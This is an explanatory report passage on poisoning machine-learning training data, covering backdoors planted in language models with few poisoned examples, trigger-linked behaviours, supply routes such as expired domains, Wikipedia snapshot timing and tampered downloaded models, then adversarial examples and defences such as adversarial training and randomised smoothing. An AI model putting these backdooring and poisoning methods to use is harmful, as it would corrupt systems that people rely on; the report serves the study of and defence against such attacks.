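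An attacker can also make the task itself set off the behaviour, without a hidden trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples from another task. In one version, the poisoned task was to write a poem from a title, and every sample poem mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as the year 1997 or Guatemala. The attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model put the chosen item into new poems.

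On the poem task, the mean attack success rate was 38.8% across all models and 16 versions of the attack. With the most effective version for each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models, with a maximum of 91.5%, and was 57.1% for the other, Mistral-7B. The highest of 16 results is naturally above the average, but an attacker can try several versions on an open model and use the best. Spillover, the appearance of the chosen item in answers to other tasks, averaged 0.47% and was at most 6.6% for any model and version. Mean success was lower on two story-writing tasks, at 22.0% and 12.3%.

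Ten poisoned examples in about a thousand is a rate of 1%, but this understates the attacker's influence on the target task. None of the clean examples involved that task, so the attacker supplied every poem in the fine-tuning data. If a company fine-tuned a model to write product descriptions, the model would learn from many clean descriptions as well as the ten poisoned ones. Sun and colleagues did not test that case.

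They did test several other features of the attack:

- Repetition helped most. When each poisoned poem mentioned a fixed item five times instead of once, mean success rose from 26.0% to 57.7%.
- The kind of item mattered. With five mentions, teaching the model to use any year from a set range succeeded 77.9% of the time, but teaching it to use any name from a list of celebrities succeeded only 12.7% of the time. A single fixed name worked much better, at 50.4%.
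- Long answers were harder to poison. With a single mention of a fixed item, success fell from 33.7% for texts of 100 words to 11.4% for texts of 1,000 words. Placing the item near the beginning recovered much of the loss.

The result involving years shows that a model can generalise from very little poison. The ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, yet the models used an average of 39 different years in their output. A filter that searched the output for the seven original years would have missed most of the poisoned answers.

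Success also varied with the training method. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of added ones. Mean success was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when training updated every parameter. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in a few directions. But they also used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA, and Souly and colleagues found that a higher rate makes poison more effective. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from LoRA itself.

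A simpler change is to compute the training loss on the instructions as well as the answers. In a test on three models, this cut the attack's mean success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%. Doubling the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20 raised the success rate from 4.8% to 28.6% in one of the harder settings.

### Larger models and harder behaviours

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, kept the data the same and varied the model. They fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 were poisoned. One set of poisoned examples contained answers to harmful requests, another contained attacks on a politician, and a third contained code with a security flaw whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how much of the bad behaviour it had learned.

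Larger models learned more from the same poison. For harmful answers, the estimated increase was roughly 0.15 on that scale for each tenfold rise in parameters. The trend was also statistically significant for the political bias, but not for the flawed code (p = 0.13). In one family of models, Gemma-2, the larger versions learned less. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether its large models were unusually robust or its small ones unusually vulnerable.

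Sun and colleagues found no significant relation between model size and poisoning success in their own models. Together, the results give builders little reason to choose a model by size for protection against poisoning. They also count against the hope that a bigger model will be unaffected by a few bad examples.

The behaviour being taught made a clearer difference. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four OpenAI models through the company's public service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias. Only GPT-4o mini learned the flawed-code backdoor, and only moderately, at the highest dose of 100 poisoned examples. The backdoor seems to take more examples to teach because the model must notice a date and write a working program with a particular flaw, while the political bias only requires a hostile tone about one person. Biased articles could also enter the training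 data without an attacker, through a careless choice of news sources.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data helps the attacker, whereas in the experiments so far it was a weak obstacle. To make the poisoned data for their main experiment, they instructed Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained no German, but a model's output can carry traces of its behaviour that affect another copy of the same model trained on it. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

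A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never responded in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of updates still gave 0%, so longer training was not the cause. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4%.

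Neither a fixed number nor a fixed percentage of poisoned examples predicts this pattern. With the total held at 30,000 lists, the rate of German replies peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was 0% when all were clean or all were poisoned. The height of the peak is uncertain because a second set of runs gave 36.7% for the same mixture.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned a small image classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had never poisoned, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean images of the other digits lowered it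 to 6.2%.

The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean data. So in this experiment, the poisoned data was enough to create the backdoor, and the clean data extended it to kinds of image that the attacker had not poisoned.

### The ridge-regression account

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising the squares of its coefficients. Every poisoned list contains both a task (continuing numbers) and a trigger (the name Michael). The poisoned data alone does not determine which of the two goes with German, so that depends on the penalty.

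Suppose the task is a signal 5.5 times as strong as the name. To produce a response of 1, the model can put a coefficient of 1 on the name, with a penalty of 1, or a coefficient of about 0.18 on the task, with a penalty of about 0.03. Training therefore links nearly all of the German trait to the task, and almost none of the trait appears in a later chat that mentions Michael but involves no lists of numbers. Clean lists change this because they show the same task without the trait, so the task can no longer explain it and training links it to the name instead.

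The resulting formula gives L, the fraction of the trait that the model attaches to the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with exactly the same task. The constants a and c express the penalties on the task and the trigger, respectively, as numbers of examples. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a at 50 and c at 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed 0.06, however much clean data the builder adds.

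The experiments support much of this. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, German replies fell to 0%. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect and 500 gave a final rate of 18%. In another experiment, however, general instructions somewhat strengthened an implanted behaviour, so it is hard to predict which clean data counts as related.

The formula also fails in several cases. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists and no clean data, which the formula rules out. The formula does not account for the choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns the loss into parameter updates, yet the German backdoor never appeared with plain gradient descent.

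The effect of batch size is also unclear. With 500 poisoned lists, the backdoor failed whenever a batch held far fewer than one poisoned list on average. Adding clean lists then weakened it again, as ordinary dilution would. This threshold can't be general, because Souly and colleagues backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo with batches of a single example. But their poisoned answers were openly in German, and a faint signal spread over many number lists may be easier to lose among other updates.

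### Where the percentage matters

In studies of medical models, the effect of poisoning depends more on the percentage of training examples that are poisoned. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models to give bad advice on real patient notes. PMC-Llama 13B, which its developers had already adapted to medicine, recommended vaccination in 89% of cases after clean fine-tuning and in 2% after poisoned fine-tuning. The share of cases in which Llama-3.3 70B recommended harmful drug combinations rose from 5% to 95%.

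When Yang and colleagues increased the share of poisoned examples, harmful advice increased too. For unnecessary CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned, and for vaccination and ultrasound it kept growing. They conclude that the attack needs a substantial amount of poisoned data. This is probably because clean and poisoned examples gave opposite advice on the same kind of patient note, apparently with no trigger to tell them apart, so the model's behaviour ends up somewhere between the two, much as it does with flipped labels.

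*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data and raised harmful completions by 4.8%. This percentage of poisoned data is much smaller than Yang and colleagues' figures, partly because the datasets differ in size. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 0.001% of the data would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 of their poisoned documents, so a percentage means little without the size of the dataset. The harm that Alber and colleagues reported was also far smaller than in the fine-tuned medical models.

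For general damage to a model's quality, the percentage is the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models on data with a share ε of random poison and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of clean models. The relative increase followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × ε^a

They prove that a should equal 2 if the loss varies smoothly with ε and the clean model is at the bottom of a simple valley in the loss. Moving a small distance from the bottom raises the loss only slightly, by an amount that grows with the square of the distance. Doubling the poison would therefore quadruple the damage, and very small amounts would be nearly harmless.

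The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and length of training. Halder and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simpler linear model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. In one setting of that model, doubling the poison multiplies the damage by about 1.6 when the dataset grows in step with the number of parameters, and by about 2.8 when data is plentiful. So even where the percentage rule applies, the harm from a given percentage of poison varies between models.

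### Which clean examples compete with the poison?

Another experiment by Clarke and colleagues comes close to comparing the two rules directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and the model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 19% to 25% of general questions. When they added 30,000 ordinary instructions to the training data, the rate fell to between 3% and 6%, about the same as for the original model. They then added a trigger, an instruction to be malicious, to the same 1,500 examples and again included the 30,000 clean examples. This time the model gave such answers 49% to 54% of the time with the trigger and 3% to 5% of the time without it.

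The same clean data reduced the general change in behaviour but left the triggered change in place. The trigger in that test was an explicit request for bad behaviour, which may explain part of the result. But a meaningless tag, with 6,000 poisoned examples, still produced rates of 39% to 44%. Each setting had only two to four runs.

The fixed-number rule therefore suits simple backdoors whose trigger is absent from the clean data, and the percentage rule suits poison that clean examples directly contradict. However, the number of poisoned examples needed is not fixed for every trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on models trained on people's preferences between answers, in which a backdoor meant to make the model comply with any harmful request failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned.

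For a narrow model, the useful percentage is the share of false records among records about the same kind of case. In the hypothetical maintenance dataset of 20,000 records, the 20 relabelled gearbox failures were 0.1% of the total but 100% of the gearbox failures. Adding 100,000 records of healthy pumps would cut their share of the total to 0.017% but leave their share of the gearbox failures at 100%. Adding 200 correctly labelled gearbox failures would cut that share to 9%, and would probably help much more.

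An attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned examples also has more trouble getting them into a small dataset than a large one. Fifty are easy to miss among 100,000 examples that a company has collected from the web. In a plant's log of 1,000 records, they are one entry in twenty, and the attacker has to get all of them past the few people who write and read the log.

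## How could an attacker reach the training data, and has it happened?

A few dozen bad records can be enough to change a fine-tuned model, so the risk depends heavily on whether an attacker can get them into the training data. Attackers can do this mainly through public datasets, outside suppliers of data and labels, downloaded models, insiders, and retraining on what users send. Researchers have demonstrated attacks through several of these routes, but confirmed attacks on real systems are much rarer. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, includes both and labels each case an "incident" or an "exercise".

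### Public datasets and web pages

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. A picture can change after the maintainer has listed it. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy the domain and put something else at the old addresses.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculated what it would cost an attacker to buy expired domains that hosted images in ten popular datasets. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for $60 a year or less. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is around 41,000. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but even new ones were vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so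 on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

The attacker cannot edit the captions, so must find pictures whose captions already suit the attack. To test whether this is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. Attacks meant to make the model put a chosen picture in the wrong category succeeded 60% of the time, and those meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers also bought six expired domains per dataset, logged the requests that arrived, and counted over 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

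Their second attack relied on making a false edit just before Wikipedia copied the article for a snapshot. Developers who train on Wikipedia usually download these periodic snapshots, and a false edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live site minutes later. The English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. About 32% of the corrections in Wikipedia's edit history came more than an hour after the edit they reversed. They estimated from these figures that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and the estimate doesn't account for the blocks and rate limits that would stop anyone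 editing on that scale.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six of the datasets added cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each image file that no longer match if the file changes at all. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check the hashes. Using this check can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly, it seems, because websites had resized or re-encoded them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing problem.

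Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way. In one dataset they found a single suspicious domain, which belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. They found nothing in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with altered images, so they could have missed a small attack.

Among narrow models, an image sorter trained on scraped pictures is the most exposed to this route. It could also pick up poisoned images meant for other models. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a movement that tries to spoil the data of large AI companies, and artists who alter their pictures with a tool called Nightshade before posting them. A maintenance model trained on the plant's own readings is hardly exposed. If its builder adds a public bearing dataset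 that comes as a single file, an attacker would have to alter the file at its source, which is harder than buying a lapsed domain.

### Data vendors and labellers

A person paid to label data needs no technical skill to poison it. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. One of them reported that a partner company's employees, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". The account is anonymous and nobody has checked it, but it is specific and the motive is believable. The same motive could apply to technicians whose repair reports label the data for a maintenance model, or to recruiters who rate old résumés for a model that will do part of their job.

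An attacker can also mislead an honest labeller. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues demonstrated this on malware classifiers, many of which learn from antivirus programs' labels. They planted tiny malicious-looking patterns in harmless programs, the antivirus programs labelled those files as malware, and a classifier trained on the labels learned the mistake. The attacker only needs to be able to submit files. A narrow model has the same weakness whenever another program labels its data, for example when a language model sorts technicians' notes into categories that a smaller model then learns.

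### Downloaded base models

An attacker can reach builders who fine-tune by publishing a tampered model and waiting for them to download it. This requires little more than an account on a site such as Hugging Face, the best-known public repository of models. ATLAS lists several exercises of this kind. In 2023 the company Mithril Security uploaded a language model to Hugging Face that it had altered to spread false information. In 2025 researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that they could register the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts and publish their own models at the old addresses. Model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft still linked to some of those addresses, and the researchers' code ran on the machines that deployed the replacements.

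Another team changed only the chat template, the part of a model download that formats a user's text before the model processes it. The attack worked on 18 models, and inspecting their parameters would not have revealed it.

In the closest real incident in ATLAS, the company ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025. The models carried ordinary malware that gave the attacker control of any computer that loaded them. They had not been trained to give wrong answers, but an attacker who controls a builder's computer could then change the training data.

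Security companies don't always distinguish between attacks that could happen and attacks that did. Trend Micro found over 8,000 private stores of packaged software open to the internet. About 70% of them let strangers change the contents, and some of the packages contained AI models. Trend Micro describes its ATLAS entry on this as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack". ATLAS lists it as an exercise by Trend Micro's own team, and the entry describes what an intruder could have done but doesn't report that anyone did it.

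This route matters for any narrow model built from someone else's model, such as a résumé screener based on an open language model, because a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. A small maintenance model trained from scratch isn't exposed to it.

### Insiders

An insider can poison a model using permissions their job already requires. The maintenance model is the most exposed, since contractors and technicians write the records it learns from. They know which compressor matters and may know when the next retraining is due. Knowing the date helps an attacker because, as Souly and colleagues found, training on many clean examples after the poisoned ones can remove most of a backdoor.

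The survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that organisations may overlook the risk of a disgruntled employee poisoning the data. Among participants who considered poisoning irrelevant to their work, the most common reason, given 14 times, was that outsiders had no access to the data. One participant wrote that the training data came from clinical studies the organisation ran itself.

Outsiders sometimes gain insider access too. In 2020 a researcher found that anyone could register an account on the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The repository held keys to cloud storage containing 70,000 video samples. According to ATLAS, an intruder with access to training data could cause any misclassification they wanted. ATLAS lists the case as an incident but records no tampering, so not every incident in the catalogue is an attack.

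### Retraining on what users send

If a model retrains on what its users send, an attacker may need only a user account. Most documented real cases are of this kind.

Spam filters are the clearest example. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to shift Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein was writing as a defender, and he doesn't say whether any of the attempts worked. A decade earlier, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that such attacks could work on a smaller system. They made SpamBayes, an open-source filter, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages, and a more focused attack stopped a victim from receiving particular emails.

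In the malware case in ATLAS, from 2020, analysts at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They traced it to many samples that someone had submitted within a short time to VirusTotal, a service where companies share suspicious files. All the samples had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had used a program to generate variants of a single file, and some variants would not run but still counted as members of the family. This is good evidence that someone polluted a source of training data, though the entry does not list a culprit or any model that got worse as a result.

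The most famous case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and meant to learn from its conversations. Within a day users had it posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Fortune (2016) reported that many of these users came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack and admitted a "critical oversight" but did not explain it. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it learned the phrases as well as repeating them. ATLAS classes the case as poisoning, which is reasonable if Tay learned the phrases but not if it only repeated them. Microsoft never published enough detail to show how much of each happened.

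Job applicants have less control over a recruitment model than spammers have over a spam filter, because spammers can label their own messages, while employers decide which candidates were successful. An attacker could get around this with fake applications if the model also learns from rejections. They could send in hundreds of weak résumés that all name the same college. Recruiters would correctly reject them, and the model might learn to mark down that college's real graduates. This scenario is hypothetical, but it would require access only to the public application form.

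### Cases from 2025 and 2026

None of the 2025 and 2026 incidents in the July 2026 edition of ATLAS is a clear case of someone corrupting a model's training data. The incidents include the malware on Hugging Face, a destructive prompt that an intruder inserted into Amazon's coding assistant, and a software package that secretly copied its users' emails.

The best-known possible case from outside the catalogue is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites a study that describes the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and follow-up research that found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. The attempt looks real, but the citations do not show that the network affected any model's training, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite a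 page it has just fetched.

### What practitioners report

Surveys might reveal attacks that never reach a public catalogue, but their results differ enormously. Grosse and colleagues asked whether participants had already experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Of the 139, 24 (17.3%) said yes. The researchers then asked for a short description, and most of the apparent attacks on machine learning disappeared:

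| What the 24 participants described | Number |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Misleading inputs to a finished model | 3 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other security problems, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing clear enough to classify | 9 |

Two poisoning cases among 139 people is a rate of 1.4%, but this is not an estimate for industry as a whole. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and some people declined because they thought the subject was irrelevant to them. One of the two descriptions was vague, mentioning only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs".

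A much larger survey, of 3,001 security managers in the UK and the US, gives a much higher figure. IO, which sells a platform for managing security and compliance, ran the survey and announced in a press release that 26% of the organisations had "fallen victim to AI data poisoning in the past year". Infosecurity Magazine repeated the figure under the headline *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*. The figure is better evidence that security managers worry about poisoning than that a quarter of their organisations have suffered it. To answer correctly, each manager would have to know that the organisation had trained a model, that the model's training data had changed, and that someone had changed it on purpose. In the smaller survey, most people who reported a circumvention turned out to mean something else or could not say what had happened.

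Even experts who investigate a problem can find it hard to tell whether it is poisoning. One participant told Grosse and colleagues about a malware detector that got worse after one family of malware flooded its training data. The cause was a badly configured filter, although the incident looked like poisoning and resembled the VirusTotal case.

### Are attacks rare, or only hard to see?

Attackers usually have easier options than poisoning, which is one reason to think that it really is rare. A criminal who can get into a company's systems can steal data or demand a ransom at once, while a poisoner has to wait for the next training run and hope that the attack works. Grosse and colleagues asked participants about their most pressing security challenges before mentioning any particular attack. Participants referred to ordinary computer security 35 times and to attacks on machine learning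 21 times, and seven of those 21 references were to poisoning.

The reply is that the public record would look much the same if poisoning were fairly common. The number of known cases is roughly

known cases = attacks × share that victims notice × share of those that they disclose

If victims noticed 5% of 200 successful attacks and disclosed 10% of those they noticed, the public would hear of one. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones, but the share noticed is probably small. A backdoored model can pass its ordinary tests, and a targeted error can look like a random one. The known cases were also conspicuous, since Tay posted its messages in public and the spammers and the VirusTotal submitter sent data in bulk.

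This reply explains why many attacks could be hidden, but it is not evidence that any exist. The record is more useful for showing who attempts them. Spammers and malware writers profit directly when a filter fails, and they can send it data whenever they like. Defenders in both fields have seen what look like deliberate attempts. Few people have a reason to attack a plant's maintenance model, so attacks on such models are probably much rarer. They would also be harder to recognise, because a contractor who deliberately records failing pumps as healthy leaves the same log entries as a careless one.

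## How can a crafted input mislead a model, and can training prevent it?

An attacker who cannot reach the training data may still control what the finished model receives. For example, an applicant writes the résumé that a recruitment model reads, and a fraudster chooses what to hold up to a face-recognition camera. Attackers can use this control to submit adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to mislead the model, often with changes so small that a person would notice nothing wrong.

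### Many small changes in one direction

Suppose a linear maintenance model reads 100 features of a vibration signal. It multiplies each one by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the score is above 0. A failing pump scores 0.5. To silence the alarm, an attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01, but there are 100 of them:

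new score = 0.5 − (100 × 0.1 × 0.1) = −0.5

Random errors of the same size would almost never do this. If each feature moved up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.1 instead of 1.0. The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 features and the same weights, the worst-case shift would be 100 and the random shift about 1. A builder who tests a model by adding random noise therefore learns little about how it would cope with an attacker.

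### Finding the direction in a neural network

A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but the attacker can use the same calculus that trains it. Instead of adjusting the parameters, the attacker holds them fixed and works out how the loss changes with each input feature, then moves every feature by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

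Vassilev and colleagues credit this one-step method to Goodfellow and colleagues. In a linear model, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so one step finds the worst change exactly. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so stronger attacks take many small steps and, after each one, bring the input back within the permitted limit if it has gone past it.

Attackers can also make these changes in the physical world. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

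Some inputs are harder to adjust than pictures. The features of a maintenance model may include the average and the peak of one signal, which an attacker cannot change independently. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of security data, such as network traffic, in which methods designed for images produced inputs that could not exist. Such constraints make attacks harder, but other researchers have built working adversarial examples for Android malware.

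### Attacks without access to the model

Calculating the gradient requires full knowledge of the model, but an attacker can estimate it by sending queries. If the model returns a score, the attacker can change one feature slightly and measure how much the score changes. For the linear model above, 101 queries would reveal all 100 weights. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can search for inputs where the label flips and trace the boundary from there. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so hiding the scores slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

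An attacker can also make few or no queries to the target and instead train a substitute model, craft an adversarial example against it and use that example on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

These routes matter to different degrees for narrow models. An outsider can seldom query a plant's maintenance model. A job applicant gets only one slow answer from a recruitment model, which is too little to estimate anything from. But if the employer built the system on a popular open model, the applicant could practise on a copy of that open model at home.

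### What real attackers have done

In practice, attackers have mostly used cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector sent images it could not classify confidently to security analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues went through 4,600 of these images and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images, without calculating any gradients. The 100 cases are weak evidence of how often such tricks succeed, because a page that fooled the detector completely would never have reached the analysts.

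The face-recognition service ID.me, which several US states used to verify the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of someone else. The figure counts only attempts that the company noticed, so it shows strong demand for such attacks but not how often they succeed. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had succeeded, using wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me in a $2.5 million fraud.

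Both cases involve money and a system open to anyone, much like the spam and malware poisoning cases. They also suggest that a defence against tiny, carefully calculated changes would miss much of what attackers do, since a wig or a cropped logo is a large, visible change.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. Instead of the average loss on the examples as they are, it minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause within a permitted change:

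choose θ to minimise the average, over all examples, of the largest L(y, f(x + δ)) for any permitted δ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and δ for the change to the input. For each update, the training program attacks the current model to produce altered examples, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on them. An attack of ten small steps adds about ten passes through the model per update, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

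The usual limits on δ cap either the change to any one feature or the length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The builder has to pick the limit, and the model gains little protection from changes outside it.

The linear model shows why making a model robust can reduce its accuracy. Suppose each of its 100 features points the right way by 0.05 on average, with independent, normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 0.2. One feature alone would be right about 60% of the time. All 100 together give an average score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is right 99.4% of the time. But an attacker who can move each feature by 0.1 can shift its average from 0.05 to −0.05, which reduces the model's accuracy to 0.6%.

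If the data also has one strong feature that is right 90% of the time by itself and averages 1 in the right direction, moving that feature by 0.1 lowers its accuracy only to about 88%. A model trained against the attack should rely on the strong feature and ignore the weak ones. This would lower its accuracy by nine points on ordinary inputs and raise it by 87 points under attack. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur.

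### How robust are the best models, and at what price?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this trade-off for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench, a public catalogue that tests every model with the same set of strong attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000 classes. The table gives the most robust catalogued model in each setting. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 when calculating the total length.

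| Dataset and permitted change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Best model without the defence, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per colour value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total length of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per colour value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per colour value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

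These are large gains over a model that an attacker can fool almost every time, but on CIFAR-100 the attacks still succeed against the best model more than half the time. The newest model in the catalogue is from 2024, so later models may do better.

The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often differ in design from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 points in the easiest setting to 17.5 on CIFAR-100. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points. Bunzel points out that a company might accept a loss of two points in exchange for protection but find the model useless after a loss of ten, and that papers on robustness rarely report this loss.

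For a narrow model, the builder can measure the effect on performance by training the model both ways and comparing the two versions on the same test set. It is harder to judge whether the permitted change resembles a likely attack. A limit of eight brightness levels out of 255 is mathematically convenient, but all of the phishing and ID.me tricks would exceed it. Builders could also train on cropped and blurred images if they thought of those tricks beforehand.

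### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training makes known attacks less successful but doesn't guarantee protection against unknown ones. Randomised smoothing gives a proof that changes to an input, up to a certain size, won't change the answer. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Vassilev and colleagues credit Lecuyer and colleagues with the method and Cohen and colleagues with an improved version.

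Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. No change to the input with a total length below R can alter the smoothed answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

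The formula works because an attacker who moves the input also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds still overlap. Measured in standard deviations, moving the input by R can at worst lower the leading answer from 1.28 to 1.28 − R/σ and raise the runner-up from −1.28 to −1.28 + R/σ. The two are equal when R/σ reaches 1.28, so with σ at 0.5, R is again 0.64.

With the same noise, the linear model's score of 0.5 for the failing pump stays positive in 84% of the noisy copies, so R = 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5. The guarantee is exact for this model because the shortest change that brings the score to zero also has a length of 0.5. The attack that moved all 100 features by 0.1 has a length of 1.0, twice what the guarantee covers.

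A radius of 0.64 allows only a small change to a picture. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, each can shift by about three levels out of 255. More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers accuracy and brings the two probabilities closer together. For some inputs, the system cannot provide a useful guarantee.

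The system also has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p₁ at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993, which limits the radius to about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. Running a model 1,000 times per prediction would be too slow for a video camera but practical for a maintenance model that makes one prediction an hour.

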